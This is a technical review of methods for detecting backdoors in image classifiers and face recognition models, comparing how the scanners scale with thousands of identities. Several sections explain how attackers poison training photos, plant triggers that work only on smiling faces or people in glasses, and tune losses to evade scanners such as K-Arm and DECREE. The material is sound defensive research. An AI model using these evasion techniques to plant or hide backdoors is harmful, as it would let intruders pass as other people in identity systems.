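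*Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Detection* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2020) used a similar correction to check training data. The check raised one false alarm across 12 classifiers trained on clean data. But the main experiments in both papers used only ten classes. With thousands of identities, the result would depend on the extreme end of the fitted curve, where a small error in its shape could produce many false alarms or hide a real backdoor.

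### Natural features that act like triggers

Some small masks work like triggers although nobody planted them, because they resemble a distinctive feature of the target class. In an example from Shen and colleagues, pasting a dog's nose onto a picture of a cat may make a model identify the cat as a dog. They also found a small pattern that made a clean TrojAI model, which classifies objects like traffic signs, mistake one sign for another. The pattern resembled the symbol in the middle of the second sign. Neural Cleanse wrongly reported this model as backdoored.

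A correction for the number of tests doesn't solve this problem, because these masks really are unusually small. In their study of finished classifiers, Xiang and colleagues adjust for pairs that the model already confuses on clean pictures, since a smaller change is enough to make it mistake one class for the other. They acknowledge that two classes can be very similar even if the model doesn't often confuse them, and this adjustment would miss such a pair.

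Shen and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on 14 ImageNet models, half of them with a universal backdoor, and it classified 10 (71%) correctly. They attribute the errors to the large number of classes and to natural features that act like triggers. But they also say that natural features are rarely confused with universal backdoors, because this confusion usually involves two similar classes. It is therefore unclear how much natural features contributed to these errors.

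Wang and colleagues don't consider false alarms much of a problem. A flagged identity is easier to imitate than the others even if nobody planted a backdoor, so they regard the alarm as a useful warning. Repairing the wrongly flagged identities reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. This is a good argument if an operator wants to keep intruders out, but it doesn't help a customer decide whether the supplier tampered with the model. Shen and colleagues argue that natural features shouldn't count against a model.

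In face recognition, pairs of similar people are probably the main difficulty. A training set of 85,000 people is likely to include siblings and lookalikes, and one gathered from the web may list the same person under two names. A tiny change to an image might be enough to switch the model's output from one of those names to the other, and a pairwise scan could easily mistake that for a one-to-one backdoor.

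## Can scanning be made cheaper, and what is lost?

A full scan runs one long search for every identity, although the attacker usually targets only one. Researchers have tried to avoid most of this work by ending the search early for unlikely identities, looking for a suspicious neuron, running one search that covers every target, or judging the model without reconstructing a trigger. Each approach relies on an assumption about the backdoor, and most tests used models with far fewer identities than a modern face model has.

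### Dropping unlikely identities early

Wang and colleagues used a shortcut called pre-selection on the two VGG-Face models. The scan runs ten steps of the search for every identity, then continues only with those that have the smallest masks so far. Shen and colleagues tried this on their ImageNet classifiers, keeping the best 100 of 1,000 classes. The time per model for universal backdoors fell from about 221,000 seconds to 43,000, but the scan classified nine of the 14 models correctly, one fewer than the full scan.

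Ten steps are often too few to recognise the target. In one TrojAI model with 14 classes, the true target's mask was still larger than most of the others after ten steps, so a scan that kept five classes dropped it. Over four rounds of TrojAI models, pre-selection was right 58% of the time on average, which is little better than guessing because about half of all TrojAI models have a backdoor.

K-Arm, Shen and colleagues' method, never drops a candidate permanently at this stage. Its name comes from the multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a gambler must divide coins between slot machines that have paid well and machines that might pay better. Here each arm is one possible search, with N arms for universal backdoors and N(N − 1) for one-to-one backdoors.

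K-Arm begins with two rounds of work on every arm. A round ends when the search finds a smaller mask that still works on more than 99% of the photographs, or after ten unsuccessful passes through them. After this warm-up, K-Arm works on one arm per round. It picks the arm at random 30% of the time, and otherwise takes the one with the highest value of

(first size − current size) / time spent + 100,000 / current size

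The first term favours masks that shrink quickly, and the second favours masks that are already small. (The published formula subtracts the sizes in the opposite order, which would penalise shrinking, but the paper's explanation shows that shrinking is meant to raise the value.) For example, a mask that shrinks from 20,000 pixels to 10,000 in 20 seconds gets 500 from the first term and 10 from the second. If it reaches 400 pixels after 400 seconds, it gets 49 from the first and 250 from the second. If a clean identity's mask gets stuck at 5,000 pixels, its value falls as more time is spent on it, until other arms have higher values.

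In a sample of 100 backdoored TrojAI models from each round, the true target had the smallest mask in only 60% to 70% of cases after the warm-up, and in about 90% by the end of the search. K-Arm was also more accurate than the full scan on ImageNet. Shen and colleagues think this is because a full scan keeps shrinking the masks of clean classes until some of them become small natural features that behave like triggers.

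K-Arm reports a backdoor if the smallest mask is below a fixed limit, which was 350 for the ImageNet models. With thousands of identities, the masks for some clean identities may fall below such a limit by chance. A limit of 350 could also miss a real backdoor, because the pattern that Neural Cleanse found for the VGG-Face watermark had a size of 574. K-Arm would detect that backdoor only if it found a pattern smaller than 350.

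### Narrowing the list with ordinary photographs

With many identities, even two rounds per arm take too long, so K-Arm has an optional pre-screening step that uses the model's scores on clean photographs. In a poison-label attack, the network learns to associate the target with the trigger and, to some extent, with the features of the people in the relabeled photographs. The target's score then tends to be higher than normal even on photographs without the trigger.

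For universal backdoors, K-Arm keeps an identity only if its score is among the top 25% in at least 65% of the clean photographs. For one-to-one backdoors, it keeps a pair only if the second person's score is among the top 25% in at least 90% of the first person's photographs. The check takes little compute because a single pass through the network gives a photograph's scores for all N identities.

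On ImageNet, pre-screening cut the candidates for a universal backdoor from 1,000 to 20. The table shows each method's average time per model and the share of models it classified correctly. Shen and colleagues used 14 models for universal backdoors and 13 for one-to-one backdoors. ABS, which searches neurons, is explained below.

| Method | Time, universal | Accuracy, universal | Time, one-to-one | Accuracy, one-to-one |
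|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 221,000 s | 71% | Unfinished after two weeks | – |
| Pre-selection | 43,000 s | 64% | 171,000 s | 54% |
| ABS | 4,900 s | 100% | 389,000 s | 100% |
| K-Arm | 19,000 s | 88% | 86,000 s | 85% |
| K-Arm with pre-screening | 224 s | 100% | 2,000 s | 85% |
| K-Arm with pre-screening and symmetry check | – | – | 4,000 s | 100% |

K-Arm with pre-screening was nearly 1,000 times faster than the full scan for universal backdoors. The accuracy figures are less certain because they come from only 14 models. A scanner that is right 85% of the time would classify all 14 correctly about one time in ten.

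The symmetry check in the last row is meant to distinguish backdoors from natural lookalikes. If two classes are naturally similar, a small pattern that turns the first into the second usually has an equally small counterpart in the other direction. A planted one-to-one backdoor normally works in only one direction, so K-Arm searches in both and favours pairs whose patterns differ greatly in size. This could help with siblings and people listed under two names, although an attacker could presumably evade it by planting a backdoor in each direction.

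Shen and colleagues tested no face models, so these rough estimates are extrapolated from their ImageNet times. If pre-screening always kept the same share of candidates and each candidate took the same time to scan, a universal scan of 85,000 identities would take about five hours instead of seven months. It would take about five days for 2 million identities and ten days for 4 million. The one-to-one scan would still take 11 months for 85,000 identities and about 500 years for 2 million.

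The share that survives could be much larger in a face model. For each photograph, exactly a quarter of the identities rank in the top 25%, which guarantees only that at most 38% of identities pass the universal test and at most 28% of pairs pass the test for pairs. Screening pairs also requires photographs of every person in the training set. Even five per person would mean 425,000 photographs for MS1MV2, and a customer who received only the weights is unlikely to have them.

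Pre-screening may also miss a backdoor planted with very few images. The explanation for why it works assumes that the attacker relabels many photographs, but Chen and colleagues needed only 57. However, K-Arm still found the one-to-one backdoors in the ImageNet test, which came from a clean-label attack that relabels no images. Pre-screening also worked on backdoors that use a different trigger for each picture, which a search for one small pattern can easily miss. It detected all eight models with these backdoors, four with ten classes and four trained on traffic signs, without a false alarm.

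An attacker who controls training can try to hide the raised scores. Shen and colleagues did this in models that sort pictures into ten classes, by adding a term to the loss that lowers the target's score on clean pictures.

| Weight of the added term | Accuracy on clean pictures | Backdoored models detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 100% |
| 1 | 78.1% | 100% |
| 10 | 71.4% | 70% |
| 100 | 65.5% | 40% |

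The attacker had to give up 14.5 percentage points of accuracy to reduce detection to 40%, and a customer would probably notice that loss. But this was only one simple attempt. Hiding the target could also require a smaller loss of accuracy with thousands of identities, since the attacker has more ways to rank it just outside the top quarter without ranking it last.

### Looking for a suspicious neuron

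Artificial Brain Stimulation, or ABS, examines neurons instead of identities. It feeds clean pictures into the model and raises the output of one neuron at a time, keeping the others in the same layer unchanged. If this consistently makes the model give the same wrong answer, the neuron may belong to a backdoor. ABS then searches for a pattern that activates the most suspicious neurons, usually ten. It reports a backdoor if the pattern makes the model misclassify enough pictures.

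The number of trigger searches depends on how many neurons ABS selects, not on N. On ImageNet, ABS took 4,900 seconds per model for universal backdoors, 45 times faster than Neural Cleanse, and classified every model correctly. But that test suited ABS unusually well, because the attackers used Liu and colleagues' method, which picks a single neuron and strengthens its connection to the target.

ABS is less reliable when a backdoor doesn't depend on one conspicuous neuron. In one TrojAI model, the neuron that mattered ranked only 134th, so a search based on the top ten failed. ABS averaged 69% accuracy over the four rounds that Shen and colleagues tested. Checking more neurons would help but would take longer, and the one-to-one scan on ImageNet already took four and a half days per model. That was 80 times as long as the universal scan. Shen and colleagues don't explain why, but the models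 in the two tests had different designs, which may be part of the reason.

### One search for every target

In a model with a universal backdoor, the right trigger gives all photographs nearly the same output. Harikumar, Le and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Backdoor Detection in Neural Networks*, use this to search for a trigger without choosing a target. They look for the mask M and pattern P that minimise

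Σ ‖f(x′ᵢ) − f(x′ⱼ)‖ + λ·|M|

Here x′ᵢ and x′ⱼ are two photographs with the same pattern stamped on them, and f gives the model's probabilities for all N identities. The sum runs over all pairs of photographs. It is close to zero if the pattern makes the model give every photograph the same answer, whichever answer that is. One search therefore replaces N searches, and the photographs don't need labels.

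The result needs a test that works for any N. Harikumar and colleagues stamp the pattern on all the photographs, count how often the model gives each answer and calculate the entropy of the answers:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ·log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of photographs that the model assigns to identity i. The entropy is 0 if every photograph gets the same answer, and it grows as the answers spread out. If a trigger fails on a share δ of photographs, the entropy is highest when those failures are spread evenly over the other N − 1 identities, so it can be at most

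−(1 − δ)·log₂(1 − δ) − δ·log₂(δ / (N − 1))

With δ = 1%, this limit is 0.13 for the 43 classes in the traffic-sign data and 0.24 for 85,000 identities, so it rises slowly as N grows.

Harikumar and colleagues trained 50 clean and 50 backdoored models on traffic signs, and another 50 of each on everyday pictures in ten classes. The triggers were small squares of random colours that worked anywhere in the picture. On traffic signs, the entropy was at least 4.85 for every clean model and at most 0.011 for every backdoored one, and the two groups were just as easy to separate on the everyday pictures. Neural Cleanse gave some clean traffic-sign models an anomaly index as high as 23.3, above its usual threshold of 2.

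The new method took about two hours to scan ten traffic-sign models, while Neural Cleanse took more than nine. The new method runs one search per model instead of 43, but the time saved is modest because that search takes about 12 minutes, roughly ten times as long as one Neural Cleanse search. The advantage should be much greater with thousands of identities, although each step would also take longer because the model has to compute more scores.

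This method depends on the trigger working for nearly everyone. A one-to-one trigger leaves most people's outputs different from one another. Even a universal trigger can go undetected at the default limit if it isn't reliable enough. One that works on 90% of photographs could produce an entropy of about 1.0 with 43 classes. This is well above the limit of 0.13 but still far below the entropy of the clean models, so a defender could choose a higher limit.

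Face models may also cause false alarms. Harikumar and colleagues found no pattern that made all outputs similar in their clean models. But the printed FIBA mask makes a clean face extractor match almost everyone who wears it, so a search that allowed such a large pattern might wrongly flag a clean face model. Restricting the pattern's size would reduce this risk, but the search would then miss large triggers.

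DeepInspect instead trains a generator, a network that produces candidate triggers. A generator that is given a target identity can learn to produce triggers for many identities in one training run, so the defender doesn't have to run a separate search for each. The defender would still have to check the triggers for all N identities, and training might take longer as N grows. *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) lists DeepInspect among the methods that assume a small trigger.

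### Judging a model by its outputs

Some detectors, such as MM-BD, don't reconstruct a trigger. MM-BD calculates a maximum margin for each identity, which is the largest lead that identity's score can reach over the highest other score. Training with a backdoor tends to make this margin unusually large for the target identity. MM-BD compares the N margins and reports a backdoor if one stands out at a 95% confidence level. This works without assumptions about the trigger's shape, but it still requires one calculation per identity.

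Other detectors learn from examples of clean and backdoored models. In *Universal Litmus Patterns*, Kolouri, Saha and colleagues train a small set of artificial pictures together with a classifier that uses a model's output scores on those pictures to predict whether it has a backdoor. The pictures and the classifier both start out random, and training adjusts them to make the predictions more accurate. To check a new model, the defender runs it on at most ten of these pictures and passes the scores to the classifier.

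Scanning a traffic-sign model this way takes about 20 milliseconds. The comparison method, a simplified Neural Cleanse that tries every pair of classes, takes about 30 minutes, or 90,000 times as long. Kolouri and colleagues measured accuracy as the probability that the detector gives a random backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. On one network design for traffic signs, their detector scored 0.90 and the comparison method 0.74. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, their detector scored 0.94, and the comparison method was too slow to run.

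Every backdoor in these tests was one-to-one. In the traffic-sign and Tiny-ImageNet experiments, the detector was trained without the triggers or class pairs used in the test models. This suggests that a fast detector can learn to recognise one-to-one backdoors without trying every pair.

Training the example models takes the most computation. Kolouri and colleagues trained 1,000 to 2,000 networks for each experiment, some to build the detector and the rest to test it. Training that many large face models would take far more computation than most scans. The detector also uses one score per identity for each test picture, so ten pictures and 85,000 identities produce 850,000 numbers. A classifier trained on only a thousand models could easily find accidental patterns in so many numbers.

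A detector trained for one list of people also can't simply be used on another. Shen and colleagues trained the same kind of detector on 500 TrojAI models, which don't share a fixed set of classes, and it scored only 0.59 on new ones. Differences in the trigger matter too. For traffic signs, a detector trained on 5-by-5-pixel triggers scored 0.80 on 7-by-7 ones. An attacker with full access to the detector could train a backdoored model to pass it, although the model's responses still differed from those of clean models in ways a better classifier might recognise.

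MNTD also trains a classifier on example models, which contain many kinds of trigger. Ma and colleagues trained 512 example models, then tested MNTD on face models with 200 identities. It misclassified more than half of the clean models and more than half of the backdoored ones. They attribute this mainly to differences in how people train their models. Changing the batch size or the number of passes through the data changes the scores, and the detector can't separate these changes from the effects of a backdoor. It would therefore probably fail on other backdoors too, not just the unusual one they tested.

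### A trigger that only works with a smile

Ma and colleagues designed that backdoor to break an assumption behind most scanners. The trigger in their "horizontal class backdoor" works only when the photograph also has some ordinary feature, such as a smile or glasses. Anyone can set it off, so it isn't a one-to-one backdoor, but if the required feature is a smile, the trigger has no effect when the wearer isn't smiling.

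To plant the backdoor, the attacker stamps the trigger on photographs of smiling people and relabels them as the target. The attacker also stamps it on an equal number of photographs of people who aren't smiling, but keeps their correct names. This second set trains the network to respond to the trigger only when the person is smiling.

The face experiments used 200 celebrities from CelebA, a collection with labels for features such as smiles and glasses. With a small white square as the trigger and an attacker who could only poison photographs, the backdoor worked on 92.6% of smiling faces and 9.6% of faces without a smile. When the attacker controlled the training, these figures improved to 99.2% and 0.4%. Accuracy on clean photographs was 97.6% without the backdoor and 96.2% with it.

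The poisoning rate (β) was 15%, or about 790 of the 5,261 training photographs. Half of the poisoned photographs, about 395, were labelled with the target's name, while the average person had 26 photographs. Counting the photographs under each name would have exposed the poisoned data.

Neural Cleanse missed all the face models with a backdoor that required glasses. Their average anomaly index was about 1.7, below the detection threshold of 2. The planted trigger works only on people with glasses, so the search has to find a larger pattern that works on everyone, and the target label's pattern is then not unusually small. ABS also missed the backdoor, probably because the backdoor doesn't depend on just one or a few neurons.

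Ma and colleagues tested MM-BD only on traffic signs, with rain as the extra feature. At first, MM-BD missed three of ten models. When they lowered the attack success rate to about 90%, it missed all ten. They did not test K-Arm or the search for a single target-free pattern. Like Neural Cleanse, that search would probably fail because the planted trigger doesn't make the model produce the same output for all the photographs.

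One-to-one backdoors also work on only a small part of the photographs, but the defender can at least try every pair of identities. With a horizontal backdoor, the defender has to guess which feature matters. Searching only photographs of people with glasses might find the trigger, but a thorough defender would also have to try smiles, open mouths, beards, lighting and many other features, each requiring another scan of all N identities.

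An attacker can combine both restrictions. In another traffic-sign experiment, Ma and colleagues made the trigger work only on rainy pictures of certain signs. The trigger still succeeded more than 85% of the time when they chose very few kinds of sign. The equivalent in face recognition would be a trigger that makes one particular employee pass as another, but only when the first employee is smiling.

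The time scanning takes also limited the research. Ma and colleagues used only 200 of the 10,177 people in CelebA because Neural Cleanse and a repair method called MOTH become much slower as the number of classes increases. MOTH searches for small patterns that turn one class into another, then retrains the model to make such changes harder. Even with ten classes of handwritten digits, MOTH took eight minutes, nine times as long as training the model, and the researchers warn that it would take far longer with the many classes in face recognition. On their face models, MOTH reduced the attack success rate to about 50% but lowered accuracy on clean photographs by 11 to 12 percentage points.

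The next table compares the methods. The largest N comes from the tests described in this section and the previous one, and "partly" means that a method found some of the backdoors of that kind.

| Method | Growth with N | What the defender needs | Largest N tested | Tested on faces | Backdoors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-selection | A short search for each identity or pair, then full searches for a few | Clean photographs | 2,622 | Yes | Those whose target looks normal after ten steps |
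| K-Arm with pre-screening | Cheap check of all identities or pairs, then searches for those that remain | Clean photographs of each identity | 1,000 | No | Very large triggers, targets with suppressed scores |
| ABS | Depends mainly on the number of neurons | A few photographs of each identity | 1,000 | Yes, 200 identities | Those spread over many neurons, horizontal |
| Harikumar and colleagues | One search, with more scores per step | Photographs without labels | 43 | No | One-to-one, probably horizontal |
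| MM-BD | One calculation per identity | The model's scores | 43 | No | Horizontal (partly) |
| Universal Litmus Patterns | Very fast check, but more scores to learn from | Hundreds of example models with the same classes | 43, and Tiny-ImageNet | No | Unfamiliar triggers, attackers who know the detector |
| MNTD | Very fast check, but costly example models | Hundreds of example models | 200 | Yes | Horizontal, models trained with other settings |

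Pre-selection is the only method tested on a face model with more than 200 identities, and it is one of the least accurate methods on other models. K-Arm has the best results with 1,000 classes, but those classes were objects and animals. Faces resemble one another much more closely, which could affect both the pre-screening scores and the number of small natural patterns.

### How few queries could be enough?

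The methods above show how long particular searches take, but a better search might need far less work. *What Response Marginals Miss* (Hwang and Seok, 2026) studies the smallest number of queries that any method would need in a simplified setting. Each query gives the model one picture with one candidate trigger, and the model returns only a class name. The aim is to find any trigger that works well enough, even if it isn't the one the attacker planted.

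The defender in this setting knows the target, has a finite public list of candidate triggers, and knows that the model is one of H possible models whose responses they can look up. The only unknown is which of the H models they have. Only queries count, not computing time.

Hwang and Seok construct two sets of H models that look equally difficult. Each candidate trigger has the same success rate on corresponding models in both sets. For any query and class, the two sets also contain the same number of models that return that class. Yet the defender needs log₂(2H/3) queries in one set and H/3 − 1 in the other. With H = 3,072, that is 11 queries compared with 1,023.

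The difference between the easy and hard sets comes from the wrong answers. When a trigger fails, the model still outputs some class, which can help identify the model. In the easy set, each well-chosen query splits most of the remaining models into two equal groups. In the hard set, an answer may rule out only one model. If the defender learns only whether the trigger reached the target, both sets need H − 1 queries, because the defender can no longer tell wrong answers apart.

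The researchers confirmed the construction by training a separate network for each possible model to sort pictures into ten classes, with H set to 12, 24 and 48. All 6,048 responses matched the design, so the calculated minimum also applied to the trained networks.

| Possible models (H) | Easy set | Hard set | Only told whether the target was reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| 24 | 4 | 7 | 23 |
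| 48 | 5 | 15 | 47 |

The result shows that two backdoors with identical success rates can require very different amounts of work to find, so a scanner's speed on one kind of backdoor does not reliably predict its speed on another. It does not prove that scanning must take more work as N grows, because H counts possible models, not identities. The target is also known from the start, while a scanner for face models spends most of its time searching for it. A customer who has the weights can also calculate how each pixel affects the scores, which gives far more information than a class name.

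Attackers can also make a backdoor harder to find. Hwang and Seok describe one existing method, GRASP, that makes a trigger harder to reconstruct step by step without greatly weakening the backdoor. Another, BELT, stops patterns similar to the trigger from activating the backdoor, so a search has to come much closer to the original. Hwang and Seok also cite cryptographic work on backdoors that no efficient method can detect. That work rules out a fast scanner that catches every possible backdoor, but backdoors planted with a few hundred altered photographs may not be as well hidden.

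## How can a model be checked when it has no list of identities?

The scanners for classifiers all use the final layer, but a feature extractor, which outputs embeddings, usually arrives without that layer. According to *DiffMI* (2025), a paper on reconstructing faces from embeddings, services from Microsoft, Amazon and Google also work with embeddings.

Few detectors cover models that have no list of identities. *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection* (Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues, 2024) compared ten earlier methods and found that only one, MNTD, had been evaluated on open-set models. Some newer detectors still depend on a list. The one in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025), for example, needs clean pictures of each class to identify that class's features.

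A customer could train a new classifier on top of the extractor and scan that classifier. Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, showed how this can fail. They planted a backdoor in an encoder, a general-purpose network that turns pictures into embeddings, so that any picture with the trigger got nearly the same embedding as a photograph of the digit one. They then trained three classifiers on the encoder's embeddings, for house-number digits, everyday objects and traffic signs. Neural Cleanse gave the digit classifier an anomaly index of 2.18, just above its threshold of 2, but gave the other two only 1.23 and 1.49. ABS also caught only the digit classifier. Both scanners found the backdoor only when the attacker's target, the digit one, was among the classifier's classes.

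In face recognition, the backdoor's target will often not be among the people the customer enrols. The trigger may move faces towards a celebrity from the training set who will never enrol, or towards a region of the embedding space that belongs to nobody. If the training set is public, the customer can rebuild the list of training identities by averaging each person's embeddings. But the customer must then run N searches again, one per person, and a dishonest supplier can leave the poisoned photographs out of the published data.

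### Searching towards everyone enrolled

The obvious substitute for the training list is the gallery, the set of people enrolled in the system. For each enrolled person with stored embedding g, the defender can search for the mask M and pattern P that minimise

average of [1 − cos(f(x′), g)] + λ·|M|

Here f(x′) is the embedding of a photograph with the pattern stamped on it. The first term is small when the pattern moves everybody's embedding close to g. As in Neural Cleanse, an unusually small mask would be suspicious.

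The running time depends on the number of people enrolled, not on N. The rough estimates in the next table use the earlier timings, with 14.6 to 221 seconds per universal search and one second per pair.

| People enrolled | Universal scan | Pairwise scan |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12 minutes to 3 hours | 41 minutes |
| 10,000 | 2 to 26 days | 3 years |
| 1 million | 6 months to 7 years | 32,000 years |

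An office with fifty employees could easily run either scan, even if the extractor was trained on 2 million people. But the scan could miss the backdoor until an accomplice enrols with the trigger, because the gallery may contain nobody near the region where the triggered faces end up. Once the accomplice has enrolled, a search towards their embedding could find the trigger, so the defender would have to run a search after every new enrolment. Each search would take between 15 seconds and four minutes. An honest employee who enrols in large glasses might cause a false alarm, because pasting similar glasses on other people's faces could move their embeddings towards that employee's.

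The pairwise scan is more limited, because it could only find backdoors that let one enrolled person pass as another. It needs photographs of the person who will wear the trigger, and the gallery has none of an outside intruder.

### One search for the whole embedding space

Feng and colleagues' method, DECREE, looks for a small pattern that gives all pictures similar embeddings, as an all-to-one trigger does. It resembles Harikumar and colleagues' search without a target, but it compares embeddings instead of class probabilities. DECREE minimises

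|M|, on condition that the average of cos(f(x′ᵢ), f(x′ⱼ)) is above 0.99

where the average runs over all pairs of photographs in a batch. It then divides the size of the resulting pattern by the largest size possible in a picture of that format. If the result is below 0.1, DECREE reports a backdoor.

The effect of a planted trigger can be very strong. In a clean encoder, adding a trigger to 1,024 random pictures raised their average similarity only from 0.22 to 0.29. In a backdoored encoder, the same trigger raised the average from 0.24 to 0.99.

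Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 444 encoders. It detected 330 of the 333 backdoored ones and wrongly flagged two of the 111 clean ones. A scan took 15 to 20 seconds on small encoders because it needs only one search. The defender needs the encoder's weights and some unlabelled pictures, which don't have to come from the training set.

None of these encoders was a face model, and all the backdoors were universal. A one-to-one trigger moves only one person's photographs, so this search would probably miss it. Feng and colleagues also report that DECREE may fail on triggers that cover the whole picture. The faint wave that worked so well for Le Roux and colleagues is one such trigger.

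An attacker who knows about DECREE can add a term to the loss that pushes the embeddings of triggered pictures apart. When Feng and colleagues tried this, the relative size of the pattern rose to 0.14 and the encoder passed the test, but the attack success rate fell from 99.9% to 69.9%. The success rate might fall less in face recognition, because the threshold for a match is usually far below 0.99 and the triggered embeddings could lie well apart and still match. The defender could lower the required similarity, but more clean models would then fail the test.

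*Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes another attack on encoders, in which a backdoor becomes active when the customer fine-tunes the model. The paper uses DECREE, with the same limit of 0.1, as one of its tests. A customer would have to scan the model again after fine-tuning it to guard against such an attack.

### One person posing as another

One-to-one backdoors escape a search for a universal pattern, but they are harder to plant. In his doctoral thesis, *Performing And Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Algorithms*, Unnervik (2024) measured how much a backdoor's success depends on the two people involved. He chose 16 people from CASIA-WebFace, a set of about 494,000 photographs of 10,575 people, and trained a separate FaceNet model for every ordered pair, 240 in all. In each model, a checkerboard on the cheek was meant to make the first person pass as the second.

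Unnervik counted a backdoor as successful only if four measures each reached 80%: the model's overall accuracy, the attack success rate, the accuracy on clean photographs of the attacker, and the accuracy on clean photographs of the victim. Most studies report only the first two, which can hide a serious fault. If a model with 10,575 identities can no longer recognize one of them, its overall accuracy falls by only about 0.01 percentage points.

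By this standard, 94 of the 240 backdoors (39%) succeeded. The choice of people made a large difference. Three of the 16 people could each be impersonated by 11 of the 15 others, while two could not be impersonated by anyone. One of those two also failed as an attacker in 14 of 15 attempts.

The number of photographs explains part of this. Success was most common for attackers and victims with about 100 photographs, and less common for those with fewer or more. With too few, the model may not learn to recognise the person. Unnervik suspects that the failures among people with many photographs come from a large imbalance between the attacker's number of photographs and the victim's. Success rates also differed by gender and ethnicity, but the ethnic group whose members were easiest to impersonate also had far more photographs per person than average, so the experiment can't separate the effect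 of ethnicity from that of the number of photographs.

The trigger also mattered. In a smaller test, a picture of a flower tattoo worked in all seven models and the checkerboard in three of five. A small square worked in one of five, and a cut-out eyebrow in none of three.

Many of the failed models no longer reliably recognised the attacker or the victim in clean photographs. A defender who has photographs of the people in the training set could therefore test each person separately, using one pass through the network per photograph, and look more closely at anyone the model rarely recognises. A careful attacker would avoid leaving this trace, as Unnervik did by discarding the models that had it.

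### Comparing the weights with clean copies

A defender can also look for a backdoor in a model's weights, without guessing the trigger or the people involved. *An anomaly detection approach for backdoored neural networks* (Unnervik and Marcel, 2022) uses the fact that publishers often name a model's design and training data. The defender trains several clean models with the same design and data, then checks whether the published model's weights are unusual compared with theirs.

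Unnervik and Marcel applied this to the layer of FaceNet that produces the embedding. They treated its weights as 1,792 vectors of 512 numbers each. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, reduced each vector to 76 numbers while keeping 95% of the variation. They fitted a Gaussian mixture model to the vectors from 18 clean networks. This model describes the data as a set of overlapping bell-shaped clusters and gives a probability for each vector of a new network. The product of those probabilities is the network's score, and a low score suggests a backdoor. The researchers repeated the analysis with the same weights arranged as 512 vectors of 1,792 numbers.

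In a test on 12 other clean networks and 22 with one-to-one backdoors, the method gave every clean network a higher score than every backdoored one. The backdoors' triggers and their positions varied.

But the test was unusually easy. All the networks started from the same pretrained weights, and the researchers retrained only the last two layers, so the backdoor had to be almost exactly where they looked for it. They also made photographs of the attacker and the victim count more in training, which may have left a separate detectable trace.

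Unnervik later repeated the test with the ArcFace loss and retrained the last convolutional layer as well. He fitted the detector on 135 clean networks, then tested it on 58 other clean ones and 18 backdoored ones. On the accuracy measure that Kolouri and colleagues used, where guessing gives 0.5, the detector scored 0.55 or 0.57 with the embedding layer, depending on how he arranged the weights. It scored 0.78 with the convolutional layer, but a customer wouldn't know in advance which layer to examine. Unnervik thinks the backdoor's effect spreads through the network when training can change more layers. Shortening the vectors may also remove the directions in which a backdoored network differs from a clean one.

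Comparing weights doesn't require a search for each identity, but the defender has to train dozens of networks for every combination of design and training set, and training takes longer on larger datasets. The defender also needs a clean copy of the training set. Feng and colleagues point out that anyone with the full training set could train a clean model and use that instead. The method makes more sense for an investigator who wants to know whether a supplier tampered with a model.

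### Checking one model against another

Model pairing, the method of Unnervik and colleagues, runs two models on every photograph and raises an alarm when they disagree, rather than trying to certify a model in advance. In the researchers' example of a backdoor, a model identifies Bruce Lee as Rowan Atkinson when Lee wears a checkerboard. A second model without this backdoor would still recognise Lee, so the two models would disagree.

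The embeddings of two models aren't directly comparable, because each model arranges faces in its own way. Earlier research had found that a simple linear map can translate one face model's embeddings into another's fairly well. Unnervik and colleagues therefore calculate

score = cos(W·e₁ + b, e₂)

where e₁ and e₂ are the two models' embeddings of the same photograph. The matrix W and the vector b make up the map, which the researchers train to bring the score as close to 1 as possible on clean faces. This took about 13,000 unlabelled photographs and a few seconds on an ordinary graphics card.

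The map translates the first model's embeddings into the second's. If a new photograph scores below a threshold, the system reports a possible backdoor. The researchers set the threshold to flag 0.1%, 1% or 5% of clean photographs. They paired FaceNet models trained on CASIA-WebFace with each other and with a MobileFaceNet model published by the InsightFace project. The backdoors were one-to-one, with either a large checkerboard or a small square as the trigger. The table shows the share of triggered photographs that the system missed when it flagged 1% or 5% of clean ones.

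| First model | Second model | Checkerboard, 1% | Checkerboard, 5% | Square, 1% | Square, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean FaceNet | Backdoored FaceNet | 0.6% | 0% | 11.1% | 4.2% |
| Backdoored FaceNet | Clean FaceNet | 1.5% | 0% | 13.2% | 4.4% |
| InsightFace | Backdoored FaceNet | 36.6% | 1.9% | 33.2% | 4.9% |
| Backdoored FaceNet | InsightFace | 49.3% | 12.8% | 32.4% | 6.6% |
| Backdoored FaceNet | Backdoored FaceNet | 31.2% | 2.0% | 12.2% | 3.6% |

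At the 5% setting, the system missed about 4% of triggered photographs on average, but a building with 1,000 face checks a day would have about 50 false alarms daily. At 1%, the building would have ten false alarms a day, and the system missed 22% of triggered photographs on average. At 0.1%, the system missed between 14% and 91%, depending on the pair.

Objects that cover part of the face may cause additional false alarms. At the 5% setting, the system flagged 13% to 31% of the triggered photographs when they were shown to pairs of clean models, which had no backdoor. Ordinary sunglasses might have a similar effect.

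The last row of the table shows that neither model has to be clean, as long as their backdoors differ. If both models contain the same backdoor, with the same trigger, attacker and victim, they will both recognise the victim and the score will stay high. Unnervik and colleagues consider this unlikely because the models can come from different suppliers. But different suppliers may use the same public dataset, and anyone who poisoned that dataset could have put the same backdoor in both models.

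It is hard to choose a good pair of models. Two FaceNets trained on the same photographs gave the best results at the 1% setting, probably because they agree closely on clean faces, but they are also the most likely to share a backdoor from poisoned data. A model with a different design and different training data is a safer partner, but it disagrees more often for harmless reasons.

The computation needed for pairing doesn't depend on N or on the size of the gallery, but the system has to run two networks instead of one for as long as it is in use. The defender needs only the embeddings, so pairing could work with an online service that returns them. An alarm shows which photograph is suspicious, but not which of the two models has the backdoor.

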